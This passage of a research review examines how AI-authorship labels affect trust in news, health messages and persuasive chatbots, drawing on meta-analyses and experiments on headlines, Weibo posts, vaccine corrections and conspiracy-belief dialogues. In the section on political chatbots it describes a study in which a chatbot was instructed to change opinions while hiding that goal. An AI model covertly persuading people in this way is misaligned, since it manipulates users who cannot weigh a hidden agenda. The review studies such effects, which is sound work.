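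Wang and colleagues suggest that support did not change because it rests on stable political views. Their data cast some doubt on this. Some participants read a version of the article that gave only the case for basic income, and others read one that also gave the case against. Support was 0.31 points higher among those who read the one-sided version, so a single article could change it. This difference was nearly the same with the AI notice (0.31 points) as without it (0.30). People trusted the labelled article less but were still swayed by what it left out. This suggests that labels may not protect readers from slanted text, but also that they may not stop an honest message from persuading people.

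Unfamiliarity may explain part of the penalty. Before the article, half of the participants read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI and answered a question about how much they had heard of it. Just over half of them had heard little or nothing, or weren't sure. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction, but by only 0.08 among those who had. The researchers had expected the introduction to make the penalty larger.

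The loss of interest also seems to depend on the setting. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), people judged full news articles to be similar in quality regardless of who wrote them, and learning that AI had been involved made them more willing to keep reading.

### What the combined evidence adds

Two meta-analyses found that labelling news as AI-written slightly reduces its credibility. Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies in a 2026 article in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. News labelled as AI-written scored slightly but significantly lower than news labelled as human-written on the credibility of both the message and its source. Wang and Huang's earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small loss of credibility, but no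 overall effect on how people evaluated the news in other respects.

Findings are less consistent about when the penalty is largest. Kim and colleagues tested whether it depends on how much the topic involves values, how much attention readers pay to sources, and who actually wrote the text. Only actual authorship made a significant difference, with a larger penalty when a human had written the article. This might be because AI-written text sounds like AI, so some readers doubt a human label on it. But Wang and Huang found the reverse for general evaluations of the news, which fell more when a machine had written it, and Altay and Gilardi found no difference. It's too early to conclude that actual authorship affects the penalty.

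Results were more mixed in a systematic review of 47 studies published since 2018, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026). Of the 28 studies with a usable result on credibility, nine found that the effect of AI authorship depended on circumstances, eight found no effect, six found that it raised credibility and five found that it lowered it. Of the 15 with a usable result on trust, four found that AI authorship lowered trust and none found that it raised it.

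Counts like these can miss a small but real effect. The standard errors that Wang and colleagues report imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. The typical study in the review had about 336 participants, and an experiment that split that many people evenly between two labels would detect a penalty of this size less than half the time. Most such studies would therefore report no significant effect even if the penalty were real and the same everywhere. The largest study in the review had about 2,159 participants, so the review's counts leave out both the British experiment and Altay and Gilardi's work, which are much more precise than the typical study.

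Licenji and Hoxha also describe weaknesses in the studies they reviewed. Only nine of the 47 had registered their plans in advance, which helps prevent researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives a striking result. Most of the experiments showed people a single article. Many studies also changed several things at once, such as the author's name, the wording of the disclosure and whether an editor had checked the text. Only one of the 47 examined disclosure on its own. Ten dealt with disclosure in some way, and five of those gave a usable result for credibility. Two found no effect, two found mixed effects and one, on a fact-checking aid, found a benefit. The review is also limited because one person selected and coded the studies and the full text of 29 potentially relevant reports was unavailable.

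### Why the results differ

*The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2026) considers three possible reasons for the conflicting results: whether readers remember the label, how polarised the topic is, and how researchers measure credibility.

What a study measures matters, because the British participants trusted the article less without changing their view of the policy. But this can't explain the whole difference between the studies, since Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no significant difference there either. Their label may have softened the reaction by describing the AI as an expert, while the British notice just named ChatGPT. The two studies also may not really disagree. A penalty like the one for headlines would be about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to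 detect differences in persuasion of 3 points or more. They could have missed a slightly smaller loss of perceived accuracy.

The kind of message probably also matters. Readers judge a bare headline mostly by what they already know and who seems to have written it, and Altay and Gilardi removed the name of the news outlet. A longer text gives reasons that readers can judge for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on facts and logic, which tend to persuade people regardless of who presents them, and they expect that labels might do more damage to emotional or personal appeals. Altay and Gilardi describe an earlier American experiment in which an AI label made full articles seem less trustworthy but not less accurate. The label did much less harm when readers could see a list of the sources the AI had used.

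Results also depend on what researchers compare the label with. If articles labelled as AI score lower than articles labelled as human, the AI label may have lowered scores or the human label may have raised them. Both meta-analyses rest on this comparison. Under most proposed labelling rules, human work would carry no label, so a comparison with unlabelled text is a better guide to a rule's effect. Showing people both kinds of label may draw attention to the contrast. In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that Altay and Gilardi discuss, AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when participants saw both.

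Comparing AI-labelled text with unlabelled text understates any penalty for AI authorship, because some readers already suspect that AI wrote the unlabelled text. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of the unlabelled group thought so and another 30% weren't sure, compared with about 95% who thought so under the AI label. The label therefore changed the minds of between a third and two thirds of readers, depending on how one counts the unsure, and the comparison would show only that fraction of the penalty. As more readers come to assume that everything is AI-written, the measured effect of labels will shrink towards zero. That could happen because people have stopped minding AI or because they now distrust unlabelled text just as much, and the comparison can't show which.

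Readers' assumptions don't explain the weak result in this case. Nearly 90% of people who saw the human label believed it, so comparing the two labels should show almost the whole penalty, yet the difference was only about 1 point.

All three research teams collected their data in 2023 or 2024, when many people knew little about generative AI. The British introduction to AI suggests that familiarity reduces the penalty, but Altay and Gilardi warn that the penalty could grow if people come to associate AI mainly with misleading content.

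### How small an effect the experiments could detect

A result of "no significant effect" means little unless the experiment could have detected an effect worth worrying about. As a rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to shift the result. The table applies this rule to the published standard errors and confidence intervals. All figures are percentages of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. (Altay and Gilardi's own percentages are slightly lower because they divide by the six possible answers instead of the five steps between them.)

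| Experiment | What it measured | AI label compared with | Effect of AI label | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first | Accuracy of headline | No label | −4.2 | 3.6 |
| Altay and Gilardi, first | Willingness to share | No label | −2.4 | 6.3 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second | Accuracy of headline | No label | −2.4 | 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of article | No label | −4.1 | 2.5 |
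| Wang and colleagues | Support for policy | No label | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Change in support | No label | +0.1 | 2.6 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Change in support | Human label | −1.0 | 2.6 |

The results on sharing are the least informative. The first headline experiment would probably not have detected a drop in sharing even if it had been as large as the drop in perceived accuracy. Most participants did not want to share the headlines anyway, so a label could not have reduced sharing much.

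The results on policy support are more useful, especially when compared with the messages' overall effect. Gallegos and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals that are consistent with the AI label reducing support by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, or up to 2.9 points compared with the human label. Since the messages moved support by 9.74 points, the label might have removed up to about a fifth of their effect compared with no label, or three tenths compared with the human label. That loss could matter in a close referendum, but most of the persuasive effect would remain.

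None of these experiments shows backfire, but only the one by Gallegos and colleagues could have, because it measured opinions beforehand. In that experiment, average support rose under every label. Every group read a message, so some of the rise may be drift that would have happened anyway, but messages labeled as AI-written could have backfired only if drift accounted for nearly all of it. Even among older participants, who reacted most, the AI label lowered support by only about 3 points compared with the human label.

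The headline and basic income experiments lack the no-message baseline S, so they can't show whether labelled items moved anyone away from the truth. They do estimate the penalty, and a message can backfire only if the penalty is larger than the message's effect without a label. A penalty of about 4 points wouldn't make a strong argument backfire, but it might be enough to make a single headline do so. Suppose a true headline would raise belief from 50 to 53 without a label. If the label always lowers belief by 4 points, readers end up at 49, lower than if they hadn't seen the headline. If the label instead removes a third of the headline's effect, they end up at 52.

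The likelihood-ratio formula supports the second possibility, because doubts about competence in that formula remove a share of the message's effect. No experiment here tests this directly. A direct test would need true messages of different strengths, shown with and without the label, and a group that reads none of them.

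## Public health and science messages attributed to AI

Few readers can check a health claim themselves, so they rely heavily on its source, and a mistaken belief about a vaccine or a food can make them ill. In most experiments, an AI label has made true health messages only slightly less credible, about the same effect as it has on news. But in one experiment from China, the label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible.

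### A label that helped false posts

The experiment ran online between March and May 2024. Its 433 participants each read eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Half the posts were about food (cancer risks and washing) and half were about preventing heart and eye disease. Four of the eight were true and four were false.

The researchers took their material from an official Chinese website that debunks rumours. They asked GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, to write the true posts by turning debunking articles into chatty popular science, and the false posts by presenting rumours as if they were science. AI wrote all eight posts, but only some, chosen at random by software, carried a red notice above the text that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's reliability from 1 to 5.

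The researchers had hoped that the notice would make people read more carefully, so that false posts would lose credibility and true ones would gain it, but the opposite happened. They published the coefficients of a statistical model rather than the average rating of each kind of post, but the coefficients show how the four kinds compare. The table sets true posts with the notice at zero.

| | Without notice | With notice | Effect of notice |
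|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |

The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.209 points. The model's other main coefficient, −0.922, is the difference between the notice's effects on true and false posts, so the notice raised the credibility of false posts by 0.922 − 0.209, or about 0.71 points. Without the notice, true posts scored 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, false posts scored 0.09 points higher, a gap not clearly different from zero. The notice appears to have eliminated discernment, whereas Altay and Gilardi's label on headlines left it roughly unchanged.

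The size of these effects varied with people's attitudes to AI. Participants rated their agreement with eight negative statements about AI from 1 to 5. On the food posts, the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.19 points among people with a fairly low score (one standard deviation below average) and by 0.44 among people with a fairly high one. It raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points in the first group and 0.69 in the second. On the disease posts, the notice again lowered the credibility of true posts more among people who disliked AI more, but their dislike made no clear difference to its effect on false posts. Participants answered the questions about AI after reading all the posts, so the posts may have influenced their answers.

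The researchers attribute the result to mental shortcuts. Many people think of machines as objective and accurate, which could lend authority to a false claim that sounds factual. People also think of machines as cold and unaccountable, which could make them trust a true post less when it tries to explain something. The researchers didn't measure either belief. Readers weren't told which posts were true, so the explanation works only if true and false posts differed in some way readers could see. One difference was that the true posts were debunkings and the false ones were rumours. The notice may therefore have made alarming claims more believable and reassuring ones less so, whether or not they were true.

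The result also rests on only eight posts. On the food posts, the notice raised the credibility of false claims by 1.05 points among people with average attitudes. The overall effect was 0.71, so the effect on the disease posts must have been only about 0.37. Each topic had two false posts, so one or two unusual food rumours could account for much of the crossover. The researchers found no significant sign that ratings depended on the individual post, but they acknowledge that they had little power to detect this with so few posts.

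How the researchers chose the posts suggests another explanation, which nobody has tested. In a trial run with 50 people, the researchers kept true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgement, ratings for both kinds of post would move towards the middle of the scale, and the result would look like a crossover.

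This explanation fits the published numbers only in part. The model also adjusts for topic, age, education and gender. If the researchers coded these in one of the usual ways, true posts with the notice averaged between 3.6 and 3.9, while false posts averaged about 3.0 to 3.2 without the notice and 3.7 to 4.0 with it. The notice would then have moved ratings of false posts away from the middle of the scale, which uncertainty alone would not do. Readers seem instead to have given all posts with the notice the same fairly good rating, whatever the posts claimed. Checking this would require the actual averages.

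### A similar experiment without the crossover

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*, did not find this pattern, although they recruited 800 people through the same Chinese survey platform in the same spring. Each participant read a true and a false news item and a true and a false advertisement, all about health or food. Half saw all four with a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI", and the other half saw no label.

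The label had no significant effect on credibility. On a seven-point scale, true texts averaged 5.32 with the label and 5.40 without it, while false texts averaged 4.05 with it and 4.07 without it. The gap between true and false texts shrank by 0.07 points with the label. Based on the published statistics, the label is unlikely to have shrunk the gap by more than about 0.27 points. A crossover as large as the one on the Weibo posts would have shrunk it by about 1.4 points on this scale.

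The researchers in the Weibo experiment suggest that their result differs from Western ones because people in China are more optimistic about AI. That can't explain why Li and Yang found so little effect in the same country. A more likely reason is that participants in the Weibo experiment saw posts with and without the notice side by side. In research on headlines, this kind of contrast also seemed to increase the penalty. The Weibo notice was also red, appeared above the text and said that somebody had "detected" AI, so some readers may have thought the platform had screened the post.

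Li and Yang did find a faint version of the crossover in willingness to share, which the label lowered by 0.18 points for true texts and raised by 0.10 points for false ones. The difference between these effects was statistically significant. However, they recruited the whole labelled group before starting on the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented. Together, the two experiments give little reason to expect that AI labels generally make false health claims more believable, though they do support testing any new label on false messages as well as true ones.

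### Campaigns, vaccine messages and corrections

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested how AI labels affect the credibility of accurate health messages. The researchers showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four. Some participants saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had generated or edited the post. These labels lowered the post's credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, on which the average was 6.12. Posts labeled as edited by AI were rated no more credible than posts labeled as generated by it.

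Long and colleagues also asked two multiple-choice questions about each post, and people who had seen the AI badge answered fewer of them correctly. The paper reports a loss of 17% of the information, but that figure seems to be the reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Since participants got about 79% of the questions right, the drop was roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight. The badge probably did not lower scores just by distracting people, because a similar badge denying any use of AI did not reduce learning. The questions tested whether people remembered what a post said, not whether they believed it.

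Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, did measure belief. They had 543 Chinese adults read a false claim that doctors advise pregnant women against flu vaccination, followed by a correction. The correction came from the chatbot DeepSeek, from China's National Health Commission or from an unnamed source. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that pregnant women can safely get the vaccine.

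| Source of the correction | Evidence only | Concerns acknowledged, then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unnamed source | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Belief was 0.41 points lower when the correction came from the chatbot than when it came from the health authority. But it was only about 0.10 points lower than with an unnamed source, a difference that could easily be chance. About three quarters of the chatbot's disadvantage therefore came from the authority's reputation rather than dislike of AI. Corrections that acknowledged people's concerns before answering them scored about 0.3 points higher. This advantage didn't differ clearly between sources, so it is a reason to write all corrections this way, not only those from AI.

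After the chatbot's correction, people's beliefs were closer to the truth than to the false claim. The experiment had no baseline, so it doesn't show whether the correction moved their beliefs towards the truth.

Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on false claims about raw milk. Corrections shown after the false claim reduced mistaken beliefs, and intentions to act on them, for at least a week, and attributing the corrections to AI made little difference. However, AI attribution made information from an expert organisation less effective when people saw it before the false claim.

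In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) found no clear sign that the source matters more for pictures and slogans than for corrections, even though pictures and slogans give readers less argument to judge. In their randomised trial, 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 each rated 50 advertisements against vaping. Half were made by AI with several rounds of feedback from young people, and half came from official health agencies. Depending on their group, participants saw no label, "Made with AI", "Made by the World Health Organization (WHO)", or a label combining the two.

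The labels made no significant difference to any of the five ratings of how effective the advertisements seemed, but the trial could have missed a small penalty for the AI label. The results are consistent with the AI label lowering ratings of how convincing the advertisements were by up to 0.40 points out of seven compared with the WHO label. A quarter of participants did not correctly remember which label they had seen, but excluding them gave similar results.

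The AI-made advertisements scored slightly higher than the official ones on four of the five ratings. When rated on how convincing they were, AI-made advertisements labelled as such averaged 4.77, compared with 4.73 for official ones without a label. An agency that used AI in this way and said so would therefore not have made its advertisements less convincing. Young people's advice may explain some of the difference, since Leung and colleagues did not know whether the agencies had consulted any young people.

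### Medical advice

The evidence on medical advice looked worse for AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four online exchanges in which a patient asked about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but they were labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or both.

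Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, and in the second experiment they were also less willing to follow it. Reliability ratings in the first experiment differed by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants rated advice attributed to both a doctor and a chatbot no better than advice attributed to a chatbot alone. They found the advice equally easy to understand whoever they thought had written it.

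In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged doctors less trustworthy, competent and empathic when they read that the doctors used AI, even if only for administration. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies of emotional support, with 6,282 participants, in which people found the same AI-written replies more supportive when they believed a human had written them.

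These comparisons were between AI and a human professional. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, instead compared naming AI as the source with naming no source. They gave 774 German adults a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks, and half of the texts ended with a note saying that ChatGPT had written them. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The note had no significant effect on people's interest, understanding, intention to act on the advice or willingness to share it.

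One reason is that most people overlooked the note. Only 41.5% of those shown it recalled that the text had named a source, and 35% correctly recalled that the source was AI. Those who recalled it were less willing to share the text than those who didn't, but they also tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so the note may not be the cause. König and colleagues also asked participants to summarise the text in a message to a friend. Only 3% of these messages mentioned AI. If people pass on health advice in this way, those who receive it will often not know it was labelled as AI-written.

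Whether people believe health advice probably depends more on its content than on its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible from a nurse than from AI, but credibility depended more on whether the advice seemed intuitive, particularly when the risks were high. This fits the models of joint updating. People may therefore doubt correct advice that contradicts their habits, such as not washing raw chicken.

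Professionals also seem to care who wrote a text. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI-written psychological advice from experts' advice, but they gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that the advice they liked best came from an expert.

### How large the penalty is

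The table gives the results for true messages as percentages of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers, as in the comparison of news experiments.

| Experiment | What it measured | AI label compared with | Effect of AI label | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo posts | Credibility | No label | −5.2 | Yes |
| Li and Yang | Credibility | No label | −1.4 | No |
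| Long and colleagues | Credibility | No AI label | −3.0 | Yes |
| Leung and colleagues | How convincing | No label | −2.2 | No |
| König and colleagues | Trustworthiness | No label | −2.8 | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Belief in the claim | Unnamed source | −1.7 | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Belief in the claim | Health authority | −6.9 | Yes |

Four of these results are too uncertain on their own to show a penalty. But all four are in the direction of a penalty and are about as large as the penalties for news, so a small penalty is more plausible than none. The "significant" and "not significant" results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Most of the large effects come from comparisons with a trusted human or institution.

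The table suggests that a labelled health message usually remains credible. Long and colleagues' participants still rated the CDC's posts about 6 out of 7 when they believed AI had produced them. The table can't show whether labelled messages backfire, because none of these experiments had a group that received no message.

### From ratings to behaviour

A health message succeeds if people get vaccinated or stop vaping, and a good rating is at best an early sign that they will. Leung and colleagues used ratings that tend to predict changes in behaviour, but acknowledge that they don't know whether their advertisements would discourage anyone from vaping.

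Two of the research teams measured behavior. Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the fictitious platform that had supposedly produced the advice. Of those who thought the advice came from AI, 18.5% saved the link, compared with 19.3% of those who thought it came from a doctor. Saving the link shows curiosity about the platform, but people could be curious and still ignore its advice. Long and colleagues counted clicks on a link to further information after each post and found no significant difference. Clicks were so rare, about 0.3 per person out of a possible four, that the researchers could not have detected a halving or doubling of the odds of clicking.

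All of these people were taking part in paid surveys, so none of this is field evidence. They were probably more attentive than someone scrolling on a phone, and they had less at stake than a patient. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, likewise find that real-world and long-term evidence on safeguards against AI-generated health misinformation is limited. A health service could get better evidence by adding an AI notice to a random half of its vaccination reminders and comparing the number of appointments in the two groups.

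### What a health agency can infer

There is only weak evidence that an agency using AI to draft its messages can keep its credibility by saying that a human has checked them. A doctor's review did not help in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, and the label "edited by AI" did not help the CDC. But the penalty on headlines disappeared when the label was defined to mean that a journalist was in charge. Findings about doctors are also inconsistent. The review of earlier research in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people trust a doctor who uses AI as much as one who doesn't in some experiments, and less in others.

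Readers' reactions may depend on how the human's role is explained. Readers of a short label have to guess what the human did, whereas participants in the headline experiment were told. Reis and colleagues mention a study in which people trusted a human-AI team more when assured that the human would make the decisions. Their own label described the reviewer only as a licensed doctor, so they did not test whether a named person who takes responsibility would do better.

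Better evidence supports naming the institution. Naming the National Health Commission raised belief in the vaccine correction by 0.31 points over an unnamed source. No correction in that experiment was attributed to both the Commission and a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much of this benefit would remain if the Commission disclosed its use of AI. The vaping trial did include a label naming both the WHO and AI, and people found advertisements with it about as convincing as those that named only the WHO. The joint label did slightly worse on one of the five measures, how bad an idea vaping seemed, but with five measures and several labels this could be chance. The CDC's posts also lost only a little credibility when AI use was disclosed, so a trusted agency can probably disclose it without much harm, provided it does so at the start. Long and colleagues found that trust in the CDC fell by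 half a point more when participants learned only afterwards that it had used AI.

These effects may depend on the audience. Leung and colleagues think their young participants didn't mind the AI label because they were used to the technology, but the trial had no older group for comparison. In the Weibo experiment, true posts lost more credibility among people who disliked AI. The people an agency most needs to persuade may distrust the agency as well as AI, but these experiments did not study such people separately. Long and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people argue about. A reader who already suspects a government of lying about vaccines could take an AI label as further evidence of a deliberate campaign rather than a sign of possible mistakes.

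## What happens when people are told that an AI wants to persuade them

A notice that an AI has been instructed to change readers' minds can reduce belief in its message much more than a label that only names AI as the author, which leaves readers to guess the message's purpose. In experiments on political opinions, such notices roughly halved the effect of talking to a chatbot, but in an experiment on conspiracy theories, announcing the AI's goal made no detectable difference. In all of these experiments, people who saw a notice still moved towards the chatbot's position on average.

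### Persuasion knowledge and reactance

Psychologists have long known that people resist persuasion more when they expect it. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, published in 1994, holds that people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, and use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* gives the example of an influencer recommending a product on social media. Followers who know that the company paid for the recommendation may examine it more critically, while those who don't know may rely on how attractive or popular the influencer is.

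On this account, a notice matters only if people learn something new from it. This would explain why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's identity had so little effect. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and they couldn't tell from that what its operator wanted.

Reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. People who feel that somebody is trying to make up their minds for them get annoyed, argue back, and sometimes do the opposite to assert their freedom. Reactance could therefore make a true message backfire. Someone who merely recognises a sales pitch can give it less weight, or accept it if the arguments hold up. People may argue against the message in either case, but anger is a sign of reactance.

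### Notices about political chatbots

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a card and a banner with an identity disclosure. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion without saying so, and quoted those instructions.

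Support rose by 13.1 points with the identity disclosure and by 12.6 points with no notice. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a difference of much more than 2 points in either direction. The intent disclosure halved the average shift to 6.3 points and reduced the estimated effect on all 60 policies.

About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure did not recall it correctly afterwards. If the disclosure had no effect on them, its effect on the rest must have been larger than the group's average. On that assumption, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the chatbot's effect by 8.6 points, or about two thirds, among those who recalled it.

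People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more but weren't noticeably angrier. Their agreement with statements such as "I looked for flaws in the arguments" rose by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. In the chats, 15.5% of them used phrases like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7% in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages, 3.4 on average instead of 3.0. Anger stayed below 2 on the same scale in every group. This looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance, but the researchers asked about counterarguing only after people had rated the policy again, so they can't show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in ratings. They also required everyone to complete two rounds, whereas in real life people who saw such a notice might close the window.

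After the intent disclosure, participants also rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and their support for penalties rose by about as much. The identity disclosure had neither effect. Some of this mild disapproval may have been about the secrecy, since participants learned from the card that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal.

Orchinik and Rand used a more general warning, which a platform could show without knowing a chatbot's purpose. Their warning was that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, another 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Some of them also learned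 which side the AI would take.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%). The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, but the second experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. The absolute reductions were modest, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, because these chatbots had less effect to begin with. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a drop of up to 2.35 points.

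### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why they believed it. An AI summarised each person's theory in a sentence, and the person rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. One group then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4, which answered their specific reasons with facts and counterarguments. A comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

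The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 17 points more than the unrelated chats in one experiment and about 13 points more in the other. The reduction was still there two months later. This surprised many researchers, because corrections usually have modest effects and many had assumed that evidence could not persuade believers.

Participants had read before the conversation that the AI was neutral, so they may have let their guard down. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this and other explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In an experiment with 1,290 people, one group's instructions included a sentence saying that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Another group read that they would debate the AI, with each side trying to persuade the other.

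| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI's goal announced | 9.1 |
| Introduced as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI instructed to avoid facts and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did reliably worse than the standard one. There, the AI still made clear that it considered the theory false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Some of the 3.8-point fall is probably drift, because in a second experiment with 903 people, those who chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system lowered their ratings by 1.4 points without hearing any argument against their theory.

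The second experiment also tested a single written message that answered the person's reasons, with no conversation afterwards. The message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, so most of the effect doesn't depend on a long exchange in which the AI could build rapport or wear people down.

### Does it matter whether people trust the machine?

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but people with low trust changed theirs too. Costello and colleagues combined one of their new experiments with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 before the conversation. Each additional point of trust was associated with a further 2.1-point drop in belief. The conversation lowered belief by 17.4 points among people with fairly high trust (one standard deviation above average) and by 10.7 points among people with fairly low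 trust. If the pattern holds all the way down the scale, belief would have fallen by about 7 points even among people with the lowest possible trust. Because these are differences between people, they may be caused by something associated with distrust of AI rather than by the distrust itself.

A better test is to change who people think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed either a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All of them talked to the same language model, but some read that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

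That result is less conclusive than it seems, because "expert" did not clearly mean a human. When participants in the expert group commented on the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they left out the people who suspected an AI, though excluding them makes the comparison less trustworthy.

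A later experiment did find a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that they believed was either an AI or a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, since people might find a machine less threatening. But people rated the supposed AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom, and its lower perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap in belief reduction.

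The true gap may be smaller, because Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and such people may be harder to persuade in general. The published statistics imply that about 180 people remained in the human-label group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would reduce that group's average fall from about 13 points to about 9, compared with 7 under the AI label, so the AI label would still have had no advantage. Deference to a machine therefore doesn't seem to explain why these conversations work, and on health topics, knowing that they are talking to a machine may make people harder to persuade.

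### Why a warning might matter less for conspiracy theories

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Orchinik and Rand, measured political attitudes, while Costello and colleagues measured beliefs about facts. Perhaps people give up a false belief when they see good evidence, whoever supplies it, but judge political advice by who gives it.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) offers a partial test. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each discussed one such view with ChatGPT, which had been told to argue for the economists' position without making anything up. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data made it lean towards the party they opposed.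 In a stronger version, Republicans also read that Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, had donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had donated to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. This version also showed each group a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other side.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the milder warning and by 0.86 with the stronger one. Warnings can therefore weaken corrections of factual beliefs too, though these removed only about a quarter of the effect. The table lists these results alongside the others. The percentages for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and for Costello and colleagues are their published estimates and intervals divided by the shift without a notice, so they slightly understate the uncertainty.

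| Experiment | Notice | Shift without notice (out of 100) | Share of the shift lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Intent disclosure | 12.6 | 54% (35 to 73) |
| Orchinik and Rand | Warnings about AI persuasion | 8.4 | 48% (37 to 60) |
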